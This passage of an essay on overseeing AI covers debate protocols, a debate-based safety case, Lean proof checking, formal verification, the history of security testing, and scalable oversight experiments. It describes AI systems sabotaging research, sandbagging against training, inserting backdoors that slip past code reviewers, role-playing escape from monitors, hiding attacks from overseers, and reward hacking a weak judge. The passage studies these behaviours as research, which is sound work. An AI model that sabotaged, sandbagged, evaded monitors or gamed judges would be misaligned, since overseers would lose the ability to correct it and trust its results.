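With the false prime, the estimator can give each of the four parts a 25% chance of containing the factor. Because the prover doesn't know where the factor is, it will probably pick a part without one, where the estimate is wrong by only 25 percentage points. If the prover divides that part into four again, the next estimate is wrong by about 6 points, and after ten rounds the error is negligible. The estimator only has to avoid estimates that the prover can recognise as wrong, which it can do without finding the flaw.

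Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always do this with computation "comparable" to the prover's. "Comparable" is a generous description, because the bound on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each subclaim added to a step, so each step can have only a few subclaims.

Honest provers can lose too, because the estimator can defeat a sound argument by slightly doubting every subclaim. The method therefore works only for arguments that are *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all *q* of its subclaims to be true, ρ is *q*, and the method has little or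 no advantage over writing out the whole argument. The method is therefore better suited to weighing evidence than to long chains of deduction.

Stability also affects how much computation is needed. An honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of times the argument divides. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, this is 1/4,096. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's gains below that, and its computation grows with the square of the precision, which contributes a factor of about 17 million. Complexity theorists may consider this factor modest, but it would probably be expensive for a company in practice.

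If no stable argument exists, the honest prover loses and the developer gets no answer, which is inconvenient but safe. Under the theorem, the human judge can be far weaker than the debaters, but the estimator must be roughly as capable as the prover. The developer therefore needs a second strong system and has to trust the rewards to keep the two opposed.

### A safety case that uses debate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has set out how a developer might use such a theorem. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends back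 a research paper, and then the developer resets the data centre. The argument for safety has four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives correct answers except in a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate from rising much.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

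The theorem about prover-estimator debate is mainly relevant to the second claim, which also requires human judges without large systematic biases. The first claim has a gap that Buhl and colleagues call major. A system might deliberately avoid trying certain strong arguments so that training never rewards them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

The fourth claim depends on how errors are distributed across runs. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, sabotage requires ten wrong actions, and the system errs on average once in 1,000 actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 9 million. But a system that made ten errors in one run out of every ten, and none in the others, would have the same average and could sabotage that one run. Buhl and colleagues recognise that the remaining errors might be coordinated. To make coordination difficult,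 they rely on the resets and on repeated debates about each paper before anyone uses it.

They do not think a developer could make this argument convincingly with current techniques, and they restrict it to settings where a few actions cannot do great harm. That excludes many of the uses people worry about most. The sketch also relied on a forthcoming protocol, and the first preprint of prover-estimator debate had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the error in the July 2026 version. A similar error in a finished safety case could matter a great deal, which is a good reason to have a machine check the proofs.

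### Proofs that a machine checks

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can also write mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Lecture notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only component anyone must trust, and call everything else, including code from AI models, "untrusted search". The kernel applies the same check however capable the proof's author is. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that this makes proof-writing an ideal job for language models, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

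In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof by an internal Claude model that VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant conjectured this algebraic relative of P ≠ NP in 1979. It concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Both formulas get longer for larger matrices. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that the determinant is quick to compute, while every known method for the permanent needs work that keeps doubling as the matrix grows. The proof shows that no small circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent.

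*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 70-page paper with about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, with 440,000 lines by the count in 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Lean had checked the steps of both proofs before any mathematician had worked through the whole of either. In this case, a simple program could verify reasoning that took a more capable system to find and that experts would need a long time to follow.

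The kernel cannot check whether the theorem stated in the Lean code is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is 3 or more. The two-line version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so it is false because 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. An expert would see that at once, but other statements are much longer. The definitions needed to state a recent formal classification of the finite simple groups run to about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the ones for the hardest groups.

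The formal theorem sometimes differs from the printed one. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports a similar gap for another hypothesis in computer science, where OpenAI's Lean code covered a weaker theorem than the company had announced. Anthropic also has a proof about that hypothesis, and copies of the AI models that wrote it compared the printed theorem with the formal one. That comparison has the same weakness as OpenAI's code review, since the writer and reviewer may miss the same errors.

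The kernel may also have bugs. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, which could let it accept a proof of something false. In the comments on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), one reader relayed the view that such bugs are rare enough to show up only in adversarial examples. Another thought an unchecked swarm of AI systems might find one and use it. Both could be right, because a bug that nobody would hit by accident may still turn up when a system searches for any way to make a proof pass.

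This part of the defence is easy to strengthen. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, notes in the talk *Lean* that users can export proofs and check them independently. A tool in Lean's package index takes the theorem from one file and the proof from another, allows only a fixed list of axioms, and can run a second kernel alongside the standard one. An invalid proof would then have to get past both kernels. But running the check can require much more than a small program. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and the job needed a machine with 96 processor cores. The author had first isolated the code, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files while the checker was processing it.

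### What a proof about a program leaves out

The same tools can prove facts about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the programs will not crash when they receive inputs under 64 megabytes at 239 chosen points, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. A library that meets these conditions could still return wrong answers.

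Arbital's password program leaked its secret through timing, which the builder's proof did not cover. The builder could add time to the model and require the program to take the same number of steps for every guess. But a real processor may take longer on the same step when the data are different. A more detailed model could include that too, but would still omit the power the chip draws. Each addition closes one gap between the proof and the machine, but no theorem can establish that no gaps remain, because that is a claim about the physical machine.

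*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells formal verification, discusses an Anthropic engineer who had Claude translate some of the company's software into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet establish whether the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing what to prove and what to assume.

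### Provably safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only way to control AI more capable than humans. Even a system smart enough to outwit any guard cannot prove a false theorem in a sound logic. They want developers to run powerful AI only with proof that it meets requirements written by people, on hardware that will not run code without such a proof. Since nobody can prove much about a large neural network directly, AI tools would extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that comes with a proof. People would need to understand only the requirements and the proof checker, not the code or the proof.

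The proofs of 2026 have greatly weakened an obvious objection from 2023, that formal proofs took experts years to write. Rewriting a large network as ordinary code remains much harder, and the proofs about libraries are no evidence that anyone can do it.

Andrew Dickson objected to the proposal on different grounds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs are about symbols and at best cover approximate models of how a system behaves in the physical world. Making proofs easier to produce does not help with this problem or with writing the requirements. A programmer with a model of the network can state "Never send the contents of this file over the network" exactly, but not "Never harm anyone." A precise substitute for the second requirement would be one more goal that a strong search might satisfy in unwanted ways.

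Dickson's objection is decisive against the hope of proving a general-purpose AI system safe in every respect, at least until somebody can state what that means. It is much weaker against proofs about the safety measures around the system. For example, developers could prove that the software controlling a coding agent's permissions never lets the agent change the payment system without a human signature. If the proof is right and the machine behaves as the proof assumes, no agent, however capable, can get past that software. A more capable agent would still be better at finding places where the machine departs from those assumptions, or at persuading the person who signs.

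## What attackers have needed in the history of computer security

For more than fifty years, people have tested computers believed to be secure, and some have recorded the time or money it took to break in. These records are the closest thing to a direct measurement of the ability needed to defeat a defence. Almost all the records concern human attackers, although AI systems began to change some of the figures in 2026.

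### The test teams of the 1970s

The US military used to protect a computer by locking it in a guarded building and admitting only people with the right clearance. In the 1960s, organisations began to share one large machine among many users, some of them at distant terminals. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), the report of a Defense Department task force, explained that isolation could not protect a machine used in this way. The task force also ranked systems by what their users could do. Systems are easiest to secure when users can only look up files, and hardest when users can write and run any program, as coding agents can.

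Two years later, a panel advising the Air Force reported on *tiger teams*, groups officially approved to try to break into a system. No known tiger team had failed, according to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The panel blamed the designers, who had expected violations to be accidental. Their controls limited the effects of errors reasonably well but did little to stop a user who wanted to take over the machine.

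The panel also estimated what an attack would cost, in 1972 dollars:

| State of the system | Cost to the defender | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | Nothing extra | $3,000 |
| Known flaws repaired | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Parts rebuilt | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000 or more |
| Redesigned from scratch | $10 million | "Blocked" |

The $3,000 pays for one person's work for a month and $1,000 of computer time. The defender would spend $500,000 repairing known flaws to add only $5,000 to the attacker's costs. In practice the imbalance could be even greater. After testers broke into one large system, its user and manufacturer spent 10 to 15 person-years on more than 250 changes. A second test succeeded with less than one person-week of work, so the repairs took over 500 times as much labour as defeating them.

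Schell (1979), an Air Force officer who had served on tiger teams, reported in *Computer Security* that the teams found serious weaknesses within hours or days in every system he had helped test. Finding them took only the skills of a competent computer professional. In Multics, the best-designed of these systems, the manufacturer corrected every programming flaw the team reported, but the team then got in through a new flaw the corrections had created. The team also hid fewer than 10 instructions among the 100,000 in the Multics operating system, which allowed it to get back in even after the original flaw was fixed. The manufacturer could not find these instructions, even though it knew they existed and how they worked.

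These two sources are not independent. Schell managed the contract for Anderson's study, and both wanted the Air Force to pay for a new kind of system, which gave them a reason to stress how bad the old ones were. But later researchers reached a similar view of repairs. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) describes early work in the field as a cycle of finding flaws and trying to remove them that in most cases never ended.

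### A system designed to withstand attack

The word "blocked" in the panel's table was a forecast. Decades later, the US defence research agency DARPA tested a similar idea on drones and other vehicles in its HACMS programme. In the threat model described in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), attackers know the whole design and have all the source code, but they cannot touch the vehicle, and its hardware works correctly. Professional testers first spent six weeks on the original vehicles, found serious weaknesses in all of them, and took control of a small quadcopter in flight.

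Researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software and proved that the new software never misuses memory in the ways many attacks rely on, ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. The testers had another six weeks with full access to the code but could not break in by radio.

In the next, harder test, the vehicles also carried ordinary, unverified camera software, which the testers fully controlled from the start. A program called seL4 separated this software from the flight controls. It is a *kernel*, the core of an operating system, and controls what every other program can access. During one flight the testers wrecked the camera software but could not disrupt the flying. They also failed against an unmanned Boeing helicopter protected in the same way. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF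 CON conference to attack the quadcopter, and they failed too, according to Gernot (2021), a notice from the seL4 team.

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and the proof that it meets its specification has about 480,000. Its developers took two person-years to design and write the kernel, 11 to prove it correct and another nine to improve their tools. Proofs on that scale were possible because the kernel is small. Nobody had to prove anything about the camera software, since the kernel limited the harm it could do.

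The proofs did not cover faulty hardware, an attacker with physical access, or radio jamming that stops messages from arriving. As another example of a proof's limits, Fisher and colleagues describe CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that its developer had proved correct. Random testing still found bugs in a part of CompCert that the proof left out and in the proof's model of the hardware. In the proven core, about six processor-years of testing found none of the errors that had turned up in every other compiler tested.

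Anderson's panel had warned that a failed attack leaves a system's security unknown, and a government might keep trying for much longer than six weeks. The failed attacks on the quadcopter are stronger evidence than failed attacks alone would be, because the proofs rule out certain kinds of flaw no matter who attacks or for how long. The tests checked whether the proofs covered what skilled attackers would try. Neither the proofs nor the tests covered attackers with access to the hardware.

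### Matching attackers to defences

RAND (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, developed a way to specify which attackers a defence should stop. The study is about the theft of *model weights*, another name for a model's parameters. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The study divides attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defines a security level for the protection needed against each. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, a developer at level 1 can stop amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, and level 5 is for a developer that a nation state has made a priority target.

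To decide what each level requires, RAND's researchers listed 38 methods of attack and asked experts to rate how feasible each one was for each group, on a scale from 1 to 5. Measures against a method start at the level of the weakest group for which it scored above 1. For example, if a method scored 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for the five groups, from weakest to strongest, measures against it would start at level 4. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker groups but feasible for at least one of the stronger two.

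The result pairs each group of attackers with the measures a developer probably needs to stop it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same pairing to research ideas, which can leak in a short conversation. Neither study can guarantee that the measures will work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes even level 5 as protection that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable institutions. The scores are rough summaries of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers.

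RAND also warns against measuring an attack by what it would cost to prepare from scratch. Finding a serious flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000, but a state that already has a stock of such flaws pays much less for its next operation. The same is probably true of AI systems. Training one is very expensive, but once it has learned a skill, each further attempt costs only the computing time.

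The five groups fit an AI system less well in another respect, because RAND defines each group as able to do everything the weaker groups can. An AI system might find software flaws as well as a government team does, yet be worse than a petty criminal at getting into a building. Overseers of AI would therefore learn more from the separate scores for each method than from a single level, and would need to revise those scores for each new model.

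### What a bit of strength is worth

The strength of an RSA key, measured in bits, depends on how hard it is to factor a product of two large primes. The company RSA Security published a list of such products in 1991 and, according to Scientific American, offered prizes for factoring them.

Until September 2026, the largest number from the list that anyone had publicly factored had 829 bits, a record set in February 2020. Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Lu used Devin, an AI coding agent made by his company, Cognition. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026).

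Neither record needed new mathematics. Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, the chips on which AI models run. The factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running the whole time. The usual formula for the running time of the best factoring method implies that the 896-bit number takes a little under seven times as much work as the 829-bit one, so the 67 extra bits of key added less than three bits of strength. The AI agents mainly saved expert labour, which strength in bits doesn't measure.

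Longer keys are still far out of reach of this method. *New RSA number factored* puts the strength of an 862-bit key at 74 bits and that of a 2,048-bit key, the minimum recommended size, at 107. That 33-bit gap means the longer key takes about nine billion times as much work to break. Keys of 1,024 bits, which some old systems still use, are more vulnerable. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to attack them with fewer resources, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

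A better attack method can matter more than extra chips. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new attack that an internal Claude model had found on some problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on such problems to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, found that the new attack would take vastly more computation against the standards than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. It would also need a large quantum computer.

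The attack matters because of how the number of steps it needs grows with the size of the system. To illustrate with invented formulas, suppose the old attack on a system of size *n* takes 2<sup>*n*/8</sup> steps and the new one takes 2<sup>(log<sub>2</sub> *n*)<sup>3</sup></sup>. At *n* = 1,024, the old attack takes 2<sup>128</sup> steps and the new one 2<sup>1000</sup>, so the new attack is useless. But if the designer doubles *n*, the exponent for the old attack doubles to 256, while the exponent for the new one rises only from 1,000 to 1,331. By *n* = 32,768, the new attack is faster. A designer who had planned to stay secure by increasing *n* would have to reconsider. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether the improved attack will threaten the standards.

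More seriously, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement days later that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies do not consider this an immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the new US standards. The weaknesses have always been in the underlying mathematics, so the old systems were never as strong as people thought. Estimates of their strength changed only because the models searched more effectively. A figure in bits describes the best published attack, and a more capable attacker may know a better one.

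### Finding flaws in ordinary software

Fisher and colleagues observed in 2017 that turning a flaw into a working attack takes very specialised skill, but that criminals sold kits of ready-made attacks to buyers who needed little skill of their own. One kit combined ten known flaws. AI systems lower the skill needed further because they can help find flaws that no kit yet includes. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, RAND's lead author, writes that he expects AI to increasingly help attackers with few resources.

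Defenders can use the same systems. They have the source code and can search it before release, and by 2026 AI could write some of the proofs that once took experts years. But a defender who finds a flaw still has to fix it, test the fix and persuade every user to install it, while an attacker needs only one user who hasn't. As a result, the skill an attacker needs probably varies more between targets. Attacking neglected software now takes less skill, and attacking software whose maintainers search it with the best models probably takes more.

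### A field whose defences kept failing

Defences made from neural networks have a much worse record than seL4. Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* describes work on image classifiers, programs that name what is in a picture. Researchers had discovered that changes too small for people to notice could make these programs badly misidentify a picture. One classifier labelled a picture of a cat correctly with 88% confidence, then labelled a slightly altered copy guacamole with 99% confidence. Over the next ten years, researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on the problem, and Carlini broke one proposed defence after another.

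A leading security conference had published one of these defences that same year. Its classifier identified about 92% of ordinary pictures correctly, and its designers' own attack did not reduce its accuracy. Carlini changed one character in the code for that attack, and the accuracy fell to 5%. The defence had seemed strong because its designers had tested it with an attack that was unsuited to it.

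Any field has some weak papers, so Carlini also looked at the best ones. The highest accuracy under attack had almost levelled off by the time of the talk. In 2020 it had seemed to be rising steadily, and a reader might have expected it to reach about 90% within a few years.

This is discouraging for AI oversight because image classifiers are an easy case in some ways. Everybody agrees on what counts as a mistake, and a computer can search for mistakes automatically, so Carlini could judge a new defence in about two days. Carlini thinks nobody can yet do this for a language model, partly because there is no mathematical definition of an answer that helps someone build a bomb. But the researchers had set themselves a very hard problem, because their attacker could examine the whole classifier and alter any pixel. Carlini advises people who work on AI safety to choose problems that do not require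 solving this one. For code review, that might mean hiding the reviewer's parameters from the code writer and allowing the writer few attempts.

Like Shah and colleagues, Carlini expects a defence that withstands an adversary to withstand accidents too. This holds if the adversary is perfect, but real testers run out of time and may miss a fault that one of a million users later triggers by accident.

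### The defences nobody hears about

Defences usually make news only when they break, so somebody who learned about security from famous failures would think defences are weaker than they are. Critics of the security mindset add that experts have an incentive to exaggerate dangers, because people forget a warning that came to nothing but remember who dismissed a danger that turned out to be real.

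The objection is right that these cases can't show what share of all defences would fail under attack. Anderson's panel knew of no tiger team that had failed, but it may not have heard about teams that found nothing, since they had less to report.

Secrecy also biases the record in the other direction. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Schell gives the example of Enigma, the cipher machine that Germany trusted throughout the Second World War while Britain was reading its messages. The two biases do not simply cancel out, because publicity exaggerates the success of attackers who want credit, such as researchers, while secrecy hides the success of those who want to continue. An AI system deliberately subverting its overseers would belong to the second group.

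Selection bias matters less when estimating the effort a particular attack took. One system was broken into in under a week after 10 person-years of repairs, and that would be true even if a hundred others had resisted attack. The most useful evidence comes from tests whose organisers fix the rules in advance and publish the result whether or not the attack succeeds. HACMS came fairly close to this, although the people who ran the programme also wrote the account of it.

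### What carries over to overseeing AI

HACMS suggests a way to use an AI system without trusting it. Developers would give it full control of one compartment, assume it will do as much harm there as it can, and focus on proving that the small program around the compartment is correct.

But the quadcopter could fly without its camera software, whereas a company uses a coding agent to get code that it must eventually run outside the compartment, somewhere important. A kernel can control which files the agent touches, but it cannot judge whether the code is good. A person or a program has to review the code, and if the reviewer is a neural network, the image classifiers are a closer precedent than seL4. Retraining that network on each fault it misses would be much like the repairs that Anderson's panel thought futile.

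The speed of change is also different. The factoring record stood for over six years and then fell twice in 16 days. A developer who measures what it takes to defeat a safety measure may find the result out of date when the next model arrives. Cryptographers face the same problem, and CIRG recommends designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly. This is difficult in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to replace their own vulnerable cryptography and expect to finish in the first half of 2027.

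Tiger teams also wanted to succeed and reported their successes. An AI system may not try its hardest when a developer asks it to attack a reviewer, and one that attacks for its own reasons would have a motive to hide the attack. A failed attack by an AI system is therefore weaker evidence that a safety measure works than a failed attack by people with the same skills.

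## Experiments that pit weaker overseers against stronger systems

Researchers can also measure the effect of the *capability gap*, the difference in ability between a system and its overseer, by having the two play a game. The system tries to get something past the overseer, and the researchers repeat the game with stronger and weaker players in each role. Unlike the historical record of break-ins, these experiments count every attempt, including failures. However, researchers have to invent the game, and the results may depend on the rules they choose.

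### From general ability to the chance of winning

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had up to 14 language models play four such games. Each model played both the overseer and the system trying to get past it. From the results, the researchers worked out two Elo ratings per game for each model, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two of them predicts how often each player wins. If the overseer's rating is *O* and the system's is *S*, then

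chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*S* − *O*)/400</sup>).

Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level of general ability, a model cannot really play, so its skill stays flat. Above that level, its skill rises linearly with general ability until it plays as well as anyone can, and then stays flat again.

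They first tried this on a simple game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Once a model has found this rule, being more capable doesn't help it. The ratings followed the expected pattern, though not very neatly among the weakest models. Ideally, every safety measure would have a similar point beyond which a more capable system is no better at defeating it.

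On the rising part, the outcome depends on the slope, which is the number of points of skill that a model gains for each point of general ability. Suppose that an overseer and a system start level, so that each wins half the time, and a new version of the system gains 400 points of general ability. If none of this carries over to the game, the overseer still wins 50% of the time. If half carries over, the system's rating rises by 200 points and the overseer's chance of winning falls to

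1 / (1 + 10<sup>200/400</sup>) = 1 / 4.16 = 24%.

If all of it carries over, the overseer wins one game in eleven, or 9%.

Giving the overseer the same 400 points makes the contest even again only if its slope is as steep as the system's. If the system's slope is 1 and the overseer's is one half, the overseer ends up 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time, even though the two are equally able in general. A developer who always reviews code with a model as strong as the one that wrote it, as OpenAI does, could therefore still see its oversight weaken with each new model.

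### Four oversight games

The slopes that Engels and colleagues measured differed a great deal between games.

| Game | The overseer's task | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | System's skill as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social deduction | Five players talk and vote to find one hidden opponent | Rises faster | Rises |
| Debate | A judge picks an answer after two models argue | Rises | Stays flat |
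| Code audit | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a backdoor | Rises slightly | Rises faster |
| Role-played escape | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a story | Rises | Stays mostly flat |

General ability helped the overseer more in three of the four games. The exception was the code audit, which is the closest of the four to what companies do.

In that game, the system altered a working program so that it gave a wrong answer on one chosen input but still passed its original tests. Even the strongest models got past the weakest reviewers barely more than half the time. Stronger models did better mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Among the programs that did work, those by stronger models were no more likely to escape the reviewer's notice. The system's rating had therefore risen because of ordinary programming skill.

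This makes the steep slope less alarming, but also a poor guide to later models. Once a model can nearly always produce a working change, it can improve further only by hiding the backdoor better. The slope could then flatten, or steepen again if hiding improves at some higher level of ability. Engels and colleagues also note that the backdoors were often obvious to people and that real attacks can involve many files.

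The escape game is weaker evidence. One model played an AI system at a fictional company, another played its monitor, and a third narrated the story and decided at the end whether the AI had escaped. More capable models won more often as the monitor, but hardly more often as the AI trying to escape. However, the game measures only whether a plan convinces the narrator. Engels and colleagues say that role-playing an escape is significantly different from escaping, and that a model that can describe a plan might not be able to carry it out.

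In the debate game, the debaters' rating stayed flat. The researchers had expected this because a more persuasive model argues better for the wrong answer, but its opponent also argues better for the right one. The result held on three sets of questions, but on a fourth, general ability made little difference to either side. Each set had only 20 questions.

### Overseeing in stages

If a large capability gap between overseer and system is a problem, developers could divide it into smaller ones. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would oversee the next once developers trusted it. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The plan succeeds only if every step succeeds, so they calculate its chance of success by multiplying the chances for each step.

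Whether this helps depends on who has the advantage when both sides are equally able. Suppose that the overseer then leads by 400 points at the task, and that every point of general ability becomes a point of skill on both sides. The system to be overseen is 800 general points above the starting overseer. In a single step, the overseer is 400 points behind at the task and wins 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 general points, each contest is even, so the chance of winning both is 25%. With four steps of 200, the overseer wins each with probability 76%, and all four with probability

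0.76<sup>4</sup> = 33%.

Adding more steps than this lowers the overall chance of success again, because each added step can also fail. If the overseer starts with no lead, oversight succeeds 1% of the time with one step and 0.8% of the time with two. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in that case.

They used the slopes from their four games to estimate how often chained oversight, with the best number of steps, would succeed against a system 400 general points above the first overseer. The estimates are 13.5% for social deduction, 51.7% for debate, 10.0% for the code audit and 9.4% for the role-played escape. The debate estimate is the highest, but it is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin.

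These percentages deserve little weight as forecasts. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no pair was 400 points apart, and the estimates assume that the lines continue without levelling off. The experiment also tested only single steps. In a real chain, a system that got past its overseer would become the next overseer, so one failure could cause others. The slopes are better evidence, at least for early-2025 models prompted to misbehave.

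Like *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) uses the capability gap between two AI systems. It models how often one system gets past the other's safeguards as a function of the difference between their scores on a general test.

### Weak judges and strong debaters

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind had weak models judge debates between stronger ones on mathematics, code, logic and problems involving images. Earlier experiments had found that debate helped judges who could not see the text under discussion, perhaps because the debaters could quote from it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that Kenton's team found smaller gains when they compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer. When no information was hidden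 from the judge, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone.

Elasky and colleagues then looked at when debate helps. They used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and logic puzzles. The debater proposed an answer, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers averaged the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

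Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 for three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers, which is the error that matters most in code review.

The size of the gap in general ability did not explain which pairs benefited from debate. In one programming pair that benefited, the debater could solve 73.7% of the problems alone and the judge 65.2%, a gap of 8.5 points. In another programming pair that did not benefit, the debater could solve 65.2% and the judge 52.0%, a gap of 13.2 points. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But a developer could test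 for both conditions before relying on a debate, and the debate would take little compute, since a single critique provided nearly all the benefit.

People may gain more from debate than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose which of two statements was true, before and after reading an argument by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate between two copies of the model, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single consultant.

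The debate group started lower, so its gain of 16 points overstates the advantage of debate. The two groups finished about nine points apart, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The best result came from combining several people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate helped some AI judges and harmed others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three. Discussion among the judges improved panels of seven drawn from different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but had no effect on panels of copies of one model, as one would expect if copies tend to make the same mistakes.

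The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two stronger models work through their disagreement step by step. This procedure did better than debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but worse by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. A weak judge apparently finds it easier to check a joint answer than to decide between two skilled opponents. The danger is that the two models might agree on something false, which a weak judge would struggle to notice.

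### When the stronger system practises against the judge

The debaters of Elasky and Carro were not trained against the judges they faced, whereas a system rewarded for a judge's approval gets a great deal of such training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker, unchanging judge model accepted its answer. The training did not use the correct answers, but the researchers had them and could see when the judge was wrong.

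At first the model got better at mathematics. Later its accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's errors. This happened even though the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone. The failure arose from optimisation, since nobody had told the model to mislead anyone.

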